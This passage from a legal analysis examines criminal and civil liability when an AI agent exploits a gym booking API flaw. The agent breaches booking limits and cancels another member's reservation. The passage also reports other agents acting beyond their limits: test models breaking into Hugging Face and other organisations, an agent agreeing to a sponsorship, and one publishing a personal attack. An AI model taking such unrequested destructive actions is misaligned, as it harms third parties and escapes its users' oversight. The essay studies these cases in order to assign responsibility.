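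But a court that thought the statute ambiguous would have to apply the rule of lenity. An ordinary member can't see the supplier's code, and a website may be the only place where she learns what she is allowed to do. The law would be very harsh if she could commit a crime by pressing a button that the site had shown her by mistake. An agent that cancels a reservation it has identified as someone else's is a much clearer case.

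The early bookings are harder to call unauthorised, because Bird was allowed to book classes and the dispute was about when. Wu discusses Oracle v. Rimini Street, a 2018 case under California's law in which the Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a forbidden method was not an offence when taking it was generally permitted. Booking through the API instead of the page looks similar. Cancelling a stranger's reservation looks different, because Bird was not allowed to do that by any method.

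**Trespass norms.** In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Kerr argues that judges should work out authorisation on the web as they do for land, from shared understandings about entry. These depend on the kind of space, the means of entry and its context. For example, an open door invites the public into a shop but not into a house. On the web, he argues, pages are open to all unless the owner puts them behind authentication, such as a password.

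The Ninth Circuit adopted much of this when it considered whether the company hiQ could collect public profiles from LinkedIn. It distinguished systems open to everyone, systems that require permission the person has, and systems that require permission the person lacks. The last group includes parts of a system that the person has no permission to enter.

The gym's booking system required a login, so it was not open to everyone. But Kerr points out that many shops use accounts only to track customers or calculate postage, and he doubts that such a login always makes what is behind it private. A gym account does a little more, because it holds the member's own bookings. Other members' names on a waitlist may not be private if everybody can see them. But a member who is able to delete those names should not assume he is allowed to, just as he would not assume he may empty another member's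 unlocked locker.

That comparison isn't decisive either. Under Kerr's rule, the line is a request for a password, which people can see, and Bird's agent had passed it honestly. Kerr's approach would therefore need to add that a login admits each member only to her own part of the system, which is a natural step because the login identifies whose part it is.

### The Auernheimer case

An American appeals court had the chance to decide this point in a case about a flaw much like the gym's. In 2010 Daniel Spitler noticed that AT&T's website for iPad owners filled in the customer's email address on its login page. The site chose which email address to show from a number in the URL that identified the iPad's SIM card, so a visitor who changed the number could see another customer's email address.

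Spitler wrote a program that sent the server one number after another, in requests that appeared to come from an iPad. With help from Andrew Auernheimer, he collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

In April 2014 the Third Circuit vacated the conviction because the prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Neither man had been in New Jersey, and AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia. In a footnote about New Jersey's computer law, the judges added that the trial had produced no evidence that the program breached a password gate or other code-based barrier. AT&T had unintentionally published the addresses. But the judges said they did not need to resolve the matter, so the footnote suggests their view but is not a ruling.

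If a future court took the hint, Bird could say that his agent had also only changed a number, but his case differs in two ways. AT&T's page responded to anyone without a login, while the gym's API required an account, which gave the gym a reason to distinguish between members. Auernheimer's side also only read data, while the agent deleted a booking. An owner who leaves information on a public page can be said to have published it, but it is hard to see how an owner could publish a power to delete.

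Kerr represented Auernheimer on appeal, so he argues that such access is lawful as an advocate as well as a scholar, though this view agrees with his general theory.

An older case supports the gym. In 1988 Robert Morris released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet, partly through flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up information about other users. Morris had permission to use some of the computers on the network, and argued that he had at most exceeded it. The Second Circuit disagreed in 1991, because he had not used those programs for anything related to their intended function. A court could similarly reason that the cancellation operation was there so that members could give up their own places. The argument has a weakness, because cancelling a reservation is what the operation does, whereas Morris had made a mail program run his code.

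### Why an uninstructed act is hard to prosecute

Unauthorised access is a crime under the CFAA only if it is intentional. Wu notes that present AI systems don't have intentions in the way humans do, so the intent has to belong to a person. Bird meant his agent to use the gym's system, but by his account he did not mean it to touch anyone else's reservation. The developers had presumably never heard of the gym, so they would not have intended any access to its system.

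The Ninth Circuit didn't need to address this in Amazon's case, because the customers wanted the Assistant to do what it did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says questions about an AI's intent were irrelevant there.

They matter far more for the break-ins during security tests, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and Anthropic's got into three other organisations. Techdirt describes a general view that the break-ins were unlikely to have violated the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a prosecution more plausible. They note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, and rely on two cases in which software did more than its owner had planned.

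In Morris, the defendant's worm spread and did damage without further direction from him, and he said he had not meant to crash anything. The court upheld his conviction because the statute then required him to intend the access but not the damage. In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a remote software update had caused unintended damage to a car. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. The ruling came at an early stage, when a court asks only whether the claim could succeed if the facts alleged were true.

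Both cases help against a defendant who says he didn't foresee the damage, but much less against one who didn't choose the access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the car. Bird chose to have his agent use his own account, so to convict him, a prosecutor would have to show that he intended the agent to enter someone else's record as well.

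The comparison with Morris is stronger for a company that tells a model to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards, and the models reached the internet through a flaw in software that connected the test environment to the outside. But OpenAI meant the models to attack its own computers inside the test, which does not show that it intended an attack on Hugging Face's.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on a CFAA provision that applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company may be reckless enough if it disables safeguards on a capable model with a route to the internet. Perhaps it is, but in the text of the offence recklessness relates to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The provision therefore doesn't remove the main difficulty.

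Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. That may lead to more prosecutions, but an executive order can't change what a prosecutor has to prove.

A user's legal position changes once she knows what her agent is doing. If it reports that it can cancel other members' bookings and she tells it to go ahead, she intends the cancellations and the agent is only her means of making them. Bird's knowledge of the early bookings doesn't show that he expected the removal, so a prosecutor would need further evidence, such as a message or an approved call.

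### Australian and British law

Australia and the United Kingdom define unauthorised access in more detail than the CFAA does. The comparison below uses the most basic offence in each country.

| Law | When the act is unauthorised | Must there be a technical barrier? | What the accused must intend or know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CFAA | The person has no authorisation, or obtains or alters what they are not entitled to | Unsettled | Intends the access |
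| Australia, Criminal Code, section 478.1 | The person is not entitled to cause the access or change | Yes, an access control system must restrict the data | Intends the access or change, and knows it is unauthorised |
| United Kingdom, Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | The person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does | No | Intends to secure access, and knows it is unauthorised |

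The Australian offence protects "restricted data", which means data held in a computer "to which access is restricted by an access control system". Whether the reservation was restricted data therefore depends on the supplier's software, and is a separate question from whether the gym's rules entitled Bird to change it. American courts tend to treat these two questions as one.

On the second point, the gym can argue that the API required a login, so an access control system kept the public away from the reservation. Bird's lawyers could reply that the system did not restrict access by members, which is what the case is about. The gym's reading seems better, because the definition requires a system that restricts access to the data, not one that stopped this particular person. If the system had to have stopped the accused, the offence would not cover anyone who had reached the data.

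A more serious offence, in section 477.2, avoids the problem because the data need not be restricted. It applies to a person who changes data, knowing the change is unauthorised and being reckless about whether it will impair access to data or the reliability of data. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, compared with two for the basic offence. A sentence near ten years would be very unlikely for taking a place in a pilates class, but the section would cover a user who knowingly had an agent delete a gym's bookings.

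Australian law also differs on whose access it is. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access or modification if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". A court would not have to decide which single party entered the system or which computer sent the request. Bird's instruction probably contributed substantially, and the developers' work arguably did too. But the knowledge requirement protects all of them if none knew that the agent would cancel someone else's booking.

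The British Act doesn't require a barrier. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Securing access includes altering or erasing data, so a cancellation would qualify. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and no consent from anyone who does. A server's failure to refuse a request would count only as evidence of consent, and as weak evidence if the gym's published rules were clear.

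In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a case with much the same gap. American Express allowed an employee in Florida to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but the computer let her open all the others as well. She passed details from some of those other accounts to people who used them for fraud. The United States sought to extradite an alleged accomplice named Allison. The judges held that permission to view some accounts was not permission to view others of the same kind. On that reasoning, a gym member's right to cancel reservation 51877 gives him no right to cancel 48213, even if the software allows both.

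The Act's more serious offence, in section 3, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. As in Australia, the person must also know that the act is unauthorised when they do it or cause it to be done.

British and Australian prosecutors could therefore rebut the claim that the server allowed the access more easily than American prosecutors could, but they would have at least as much trouble with the claim that the user didn't know. If Bird's account is true, he learned of the cancellation only after it happened, and the member would have to seek any remedy under negligence, agency or contract law.

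## Who pays for the harm when an agent exploits a flaw?

A civil claimant may need to prove only that a defendant was careless, broke a contract or sold a defective product, and usually doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break into a computer. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit left open tort claims, which seek compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract.

Few people would sue over a place in a pilates class, so an example with a larger loss makes the claims easier to compare. Suppose a self-employed instructor has reserved the gym's studio for a Saturday workshop. A member asks his agent whether it can get him the studio that day. The agent finds that the API doesn't check who holds a reservation, and cancels the instructor's. She refunds her customers, still has to pay a guest teacher, and loses $10,000.

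### Why nobody can sue the agent

The instructor can't recover the money from the agent, because only a legal person can be liable. Software is not a legal person, as the lawyer Hayden Delaney said of the gym case in remarks reported by The Next Web. An agent also has no money of its own.

A company also can't escape liability by blaming its software. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, describes a Canadian case in which an airline argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had said about bereavement fares. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But the claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm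 or that someone else was more at fault.

A human agent who exceeds their authority can be made to pay for the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on sending a document but spends $150, and who may owe the extra $50. If an AI agent overspends, the loss has to fall on the user, a company or the victim instead.

### The user

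The instructor's most likely claim against the member is negligence. She must prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he was careless, and that his carelessness caused her loss.

The duty of care may be the hardest part for the instructor to establish, because she lost only money. Courts allow claims for purely financial loss much less readily than claims for injury or damaged property. Australia's High Court allowed one in Perre v Apand (1999), after a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm and neighbouring growers could no longer sell their own healthy potatoes in another state. The judges gave weight to the growers' inability to protect themselves and to the company's knowledge of the risk. The instructor is just as vulnerable, but the case helps her more against the booking supplier, which knows whose reservations it holds, than against a member who has never heard of her.

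Whether the member was careless depends on what he knew and what he let the agent do. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) lists ignoring earlier warnings, disabling safety controls and granting excessive permissions among the facts that could count against whoever operates an agent. The list concerns criminal intent, but the same facts matter in negligence, where the claimant has less to prove. Bird received such a warning when his agent reported how it had made the early bookings.

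The member's best defence is that he asked an ordinary question and could not have expected the agent to cancel a stranger's reservation. That defence is weaker now than it was in April 2026, because press coverage of the gym case has made such behaviour easier to foresee.

The gym has a simpler claim against him if its membership terms make him responsible for everything done through his account. It would need to prove only the breach and the resulting loss, not carelessness. The instructor could not rely on those terms, because she is not a party to his contract.

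### Authority, and keeping the benefit

Another way to make the member pay is to treat the cancellation as his own act. Under agency law, a principal is legally responsible for what an agent does with actual authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. An agent told to book a studio may therefore read the timetable, but it needs much clearer instructions to cancel someone else's booking.

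Software doesn't hold reasonable beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court would probably look at the user's commands and settings instead. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user may also give an agent implied authority by repeatedly letting it do a kind of task. A member who accepts three early bookings without complaint may have authorised a fourth, but not a cancellation.

A business that deals with an agent may also rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct makes it reasonable to believe that the agent is authorised to act. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which was outside the task. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.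 Whether the organisers could have enforced the sponsorship would depend on what Heyneman himself had led them to believe, however confidently the agent wrote.

A principal can also **ratify** an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards, and the law then treats the act as if he had authorised it from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who was the lead drafter of the Restatement, finds this doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged from the perspective of theory".

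The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a standard instruction for juries, sets out three things to prove:

1. The agent claimed to act for the principal but had no authority for the act.
2. The principal later learned of the act and of all the material facts.
3. The principal then approved it.

A jury may infer approval if the principal "voluntarily keeps the benefits" after learning what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* is worded more strictly and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised obligation ratifies it without saying so. Because that rule concerns obligations, it fits a sponsorship deal better than a deleted booking.

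If the member learns that his agent cancelled the instructor's reservation and uses the studio anyway, he has probably adopted the cancellation, because he can't accept the room while rejecting how he got it. He would then be responsible to the instructor, though that would not make the cancellation proper.

If the agent tells the member only that the studio is now his, he doesn't know the material facts. But he can't always avoid ratification by not asking. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case about unlawful advertising texts, in which one company escaped liability for its agent's message because it didn't know of the violation and knew nothing that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A member who had seen the studio fully booked an hour earlier would have more reason to ask.

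Bird asked his agent to undo the cancellation as soon as he heard of it, which is close to rejecting it. If he stayed third on the waitlist, he kept only a small benefit. The case for ratification is stronger for the early bookings, because the agent had told him how it made them. If he kept them, he probably ratified the breach of the booking limit.

Ratification may also not apply to an AI agent's acts. In the case about the texts, four other companies could not ratify the message because the sender was not their agent and did not claim to be. If a court regards an AI agent as only a tool, the user may likewise have no agent whose act he could ratify. The court could still treat his use of the studio as evidence of what he had wanted.

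### The agent developer and the model developer

The instructor may have a better claim against the company that made the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that agents are defectively designed because they lack guardrails or don't ask for approval before high-stakes actions. A claimant would usually have to show that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented the loss. Software that holds a cancellation until the user approves it is plainly feasible. Claimants may also argue that the developer failed to warn users what the agent might do.

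The developer's best defence is that the user chose to give a general-purpose agent full access. Frankfurt Kurnit expects agent suppliers to require human oversight in their contracts, which would strengthen this defence. The defence would be less convincing if the developer knew that users approve most prompts without reading them.

OpenClaw's developers would find it hard to argue that they had no notice that an agent could cause harm unprompted. Yao reports that in February 2026 an agent in a similar set-up published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom and had not reviewed the post. But a claimant would still need to show that volunteers who give away software owe a duty to strangers affected by its use.

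Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task with an employee. An employer is liable for an employee who takes a small detour at work, but not for one who goes off on a "frolic" of his own. Yao also applies strict product liability to such drift, meaning liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness. This puts more of the loss on the agent's maker, which is sensible because an employee on a frolic can be sued and software can't. In the studio case, searching for a free room was part of the task, and the drift began when the agent cancelled a reservation without asking. A log of the agent's calls would show where that happened.

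A claim against the model developer has to connect the loss to the model, not just to the software around it. Anthropic had reported "overly agentic" behaviour in Opus 4.6 before releasing it, so it could foresee this kind of conduct, though not the particular gym. Yao accepts that foreseeing a general kind of failure can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. The model developer's best defence is that the agent developer and the user decided which tools the model could use and whether a tool call needed approval.

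In Mobley v. Workday, an American court let job applicants proceed directly against an AI supplier over alleged discrimination by its screening software, accepting that the supplier could be liable as an "agent" of the employers who used it. That reasoning helps the instructor very little, because it concerned discrimination in hiring, a task the employers had handed over to Workday. Florida is suing OpenAI for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, but its complaint concerns what ChatGPT said to people.

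### California's suit against OpenAI

A California case is much closer to the subject. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

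Under this theory, it is enough that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive steps to complete a task and that the test environment might not contain them, even if it didn't foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

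OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

The case arose from testing, so it is only a limited guide to the gym. OpenAI ran the models itself, without the protections it builds into its released products, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with its ordinary safety training and Bird ran it in someone else's software. A court could accept California's whole argument and still find that Anthropic had taken reasonable care.

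California's suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but not compensation for a victim's losses. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties, which would total $3.5 million if a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation by each defendant.

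### The gym and its software supplier

The instructor has a contract with the gym, so she can claim that it failed to provide the studio she had reserved. She wouldn't have to explain how the agent worked. Australian consumer law adds a guarantee of due care and skill to most small contracts for services, and the gym can't fully exclude it.

The gym's best defence to a negligence claim is that it chose a reputable supplier and could not inspect the code. That defence is much weaker against a contract claim, because it was the gym that promised her the studio, not the supplier. If the gym is liable to her, it can claim against the supplier under the contract between them, subject to any limit on liability.

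The instructor would have to rely mainly on negligence in a claim against the supplier. She could show that the missing check is a well-known flaw that is cheap to fix, and that the supplier had made the same kind of check elsewhere in its API. The supplier would reply that it owed her no duty and that the agent caused the loss. The second argument is weak, because the check is meant to prevent one member from changing another's booking.

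A gym reservation also contains personal data. Article 32 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. This duty applies both to the gym, which decides how to use the data, and to any supplier that processes the data for it. Under Article 82, a person can claim compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation.

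In a 2023 case against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had obtained data on millions of people, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it could not escape liability merely because outsiders had caused the harm. A booking supplier in the same position would struggle to justify leaving out two lines of code that prevent one of the best-known API flaws.

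A gym in Melbourne would normally come under Australian law instead. Australian Privacy Principle 11 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. Cancelling a stranger's reservation is fairly clearly unauthorised modification. The Privacy Act has long exempted most small businesses, but not those that provide health services and hold health information. The regulator has counted gyms among those businesses. People usually enforce the principle by complaining to the regulator, which can order compensation, so a claim need not cost more than the loss.

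### The European Union's new rules on defective products

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union will have a further claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market from that date, including software, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. Commercial agents, AI models and booking systems can therefore all be covered.

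A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Union explains in the preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. A cybersecurity vulnerability can also make a product defective, so both the agent and the booking system in the studio case might be defective.

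The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be hard for someone who had to explain an AI model, so courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it has been ordered to produce. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

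Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the loss. The preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a vulnerability. If the agent was careless and the booking system lacked a check, neither the agent's maker nor the booking supplier could pay the victim less because of the other's failure. If both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

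Yet the instructor would get no compensation under these rules. They cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. Her reservation is data, but it is excluded because the gym uses it for professional purposes. The directive would be more useful to a family whose agent deleted the only copies of their photographs.

Free, open-source software also falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. This may protect OpenClaw's developers, depending on how the foundation operates. It would not protect a company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold, or the developer of a commercial model.

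### How a court might divide the $10,000

Either an ownership check by the supplier or a more careful agent would have prevented the loss, so the law can treat both failures as causes. Someone who steals from an unlocked locker is still responsible for the theft, and the supplier's carelessness likewise doesn't excuse the agent's side.

The owner's carelessness matters more when the owner is the claimant. Under comparative fault, a court reduces a claimant's damages by its share of the blame, so a careless gym that sued a member over lost bookings might recover only part of its loss. A few American states still follow an older rule under which a claimant who was at all careless usually recovers nothing.

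Suppose a court finds that everyone involved owed the instructor a duty of care. It assigns 40% of the fault to the supplier for the missing check and 30% to the agent developer for letting the agent cancel a reservation without approval. The gym gets 10% for ignoring an earlier complaint about vanished bookings, and the user 10% for granting full access after a similar incident. The instructor gets the last 10% because an automatic email had told her of the cancellation two days before she read it. (The model developer is left out to keep the sum simple.)

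In Victoria, where Melbourne is, each careless defendant normally pays only its own share of a purely financial loss. The instructor would collect a total of $9,000 from the four defendants and bear $1,000 herself. In places with joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $9,000 from any one of them, and that defendant would then have to recover the others' shares.

Contracts can change the result considerably. Suppose she collects the $9,000 from the gym. The gym's contract with the supplier caps the supplier's liability to it at a year's fees, or $1,200. The user has accepted terms in which the agent developer disclaims liability and requires him to repay any damages it has to pay because of his use of the agent.

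| Party | Share of fault | Pays or loses by fault alone | Pays or loses after the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | 40% | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| Agent developer | 30% | $3,000 | $0 |
| Gym | 10% | $1,000 | $3,800 |
| User | 10% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Instructor | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The supplier and the agent developer were together 70% at fault but bear 12% of the loss, while the gym and the user were 20% at fault and bear 78%. The instructor's position doesn't change, because she never agreed to either contract. A court might refuse to enforce the user's promise as an unfair term in a consumer contract, and the developer would then bear the $3,000 loss. A court is less likely to help the gym in this way if the gym negotiated its terms.

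### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Frankfurt Kurnit says that finding the responsible party means asking who was best placed to prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a more exact version of this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law places a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, that party has a reason to prevent it, and society spends less on accidents and precautions combined.

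A related test for carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the loss, p, multiplied by its size, L:

`B < p × L`

Suppose the supplier serves 500 gyms, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a $10,000 loss through the missing check. The expected loss is $10 a year for one gym but $5,000 for all of them. If finding and fixing the flaw costs $2,000, the supplier should do it, but no single gym should spend that much to avoid an expected loss of $10. By this argument, the supplier should clearly pay for harm caused through the missing check.

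The answer is different when the agent does something its user didn't ask for. An agent that cancels things without asking may do harm at thousands of services, and sometimes no server could detect the mistake, as when the agent cancels its own user's class. The agent developer can require approval for such calls once, in its own software, and the model developer can train the model to stop and ask. The user could prevent the harm by watching every call, but then the agent would save little work.

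The supplier and the agent developer can therefore both be in a position to prevent the same harm at low cost. If the law put the whole loss on the supplier because its repair cost least, agent developers would have less reason to take a precaution that also protects people elsewhere. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model of users, agent providers and platforms. An agent provider invests too little in safety because some of the harm falls on others, so it gains only part of the value of making its agent safer. The paper proposes requiring platforms to admit agents that meet a verified standard, while letting them refuse the rest. Its simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate the size of the problem.

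The economic argument also depends on someone bringing a claim. The member who lost a waitlist place would not spend thousands of dollars to recover the price of a class. If a flaw causes 1,000 such losses and nobody sues, the supplier pays nothing, even if the flaw would have been cheap to fix. Regulators can reduce this problem because they can act on many small losses together.

**Fairness to third parties.** The person who could most easily have prevented a loss may have done nothing wrong. The instructor could have avoided much of her loss by reading an email, which takes less effort than changing any software. If the law assigned responsibility only by ease of prevention, everyone might have to check their bookings every morning in case a stranger's agent had cancelled them. In its complaint against OpenAI, California objects to a similar result, arguing that the public should not have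 to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

That principle is right for the instructor but goes too far if it also covers service owners. The supplier needed an ownership check long before agents existed, to keep customers out of one another's records. California's complaint concerns models that found new vulnerabilities, and requiring every website to withstand such models would be a much heavier burden than requiring an ownership check.

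It is also fairer to let a victim collect the whole amount from one defendant. The instructor may not know which software the member used, and the member may have no money. A gym with a tenth of the fault may then have to pay nearly everything and try to recover the others' shares from them. That is hard on a small business, but the gym chose the supplier, signed the contract that limited its claim and could have insured against the loss. The instructor had no say in choosing the booking software or the agent.
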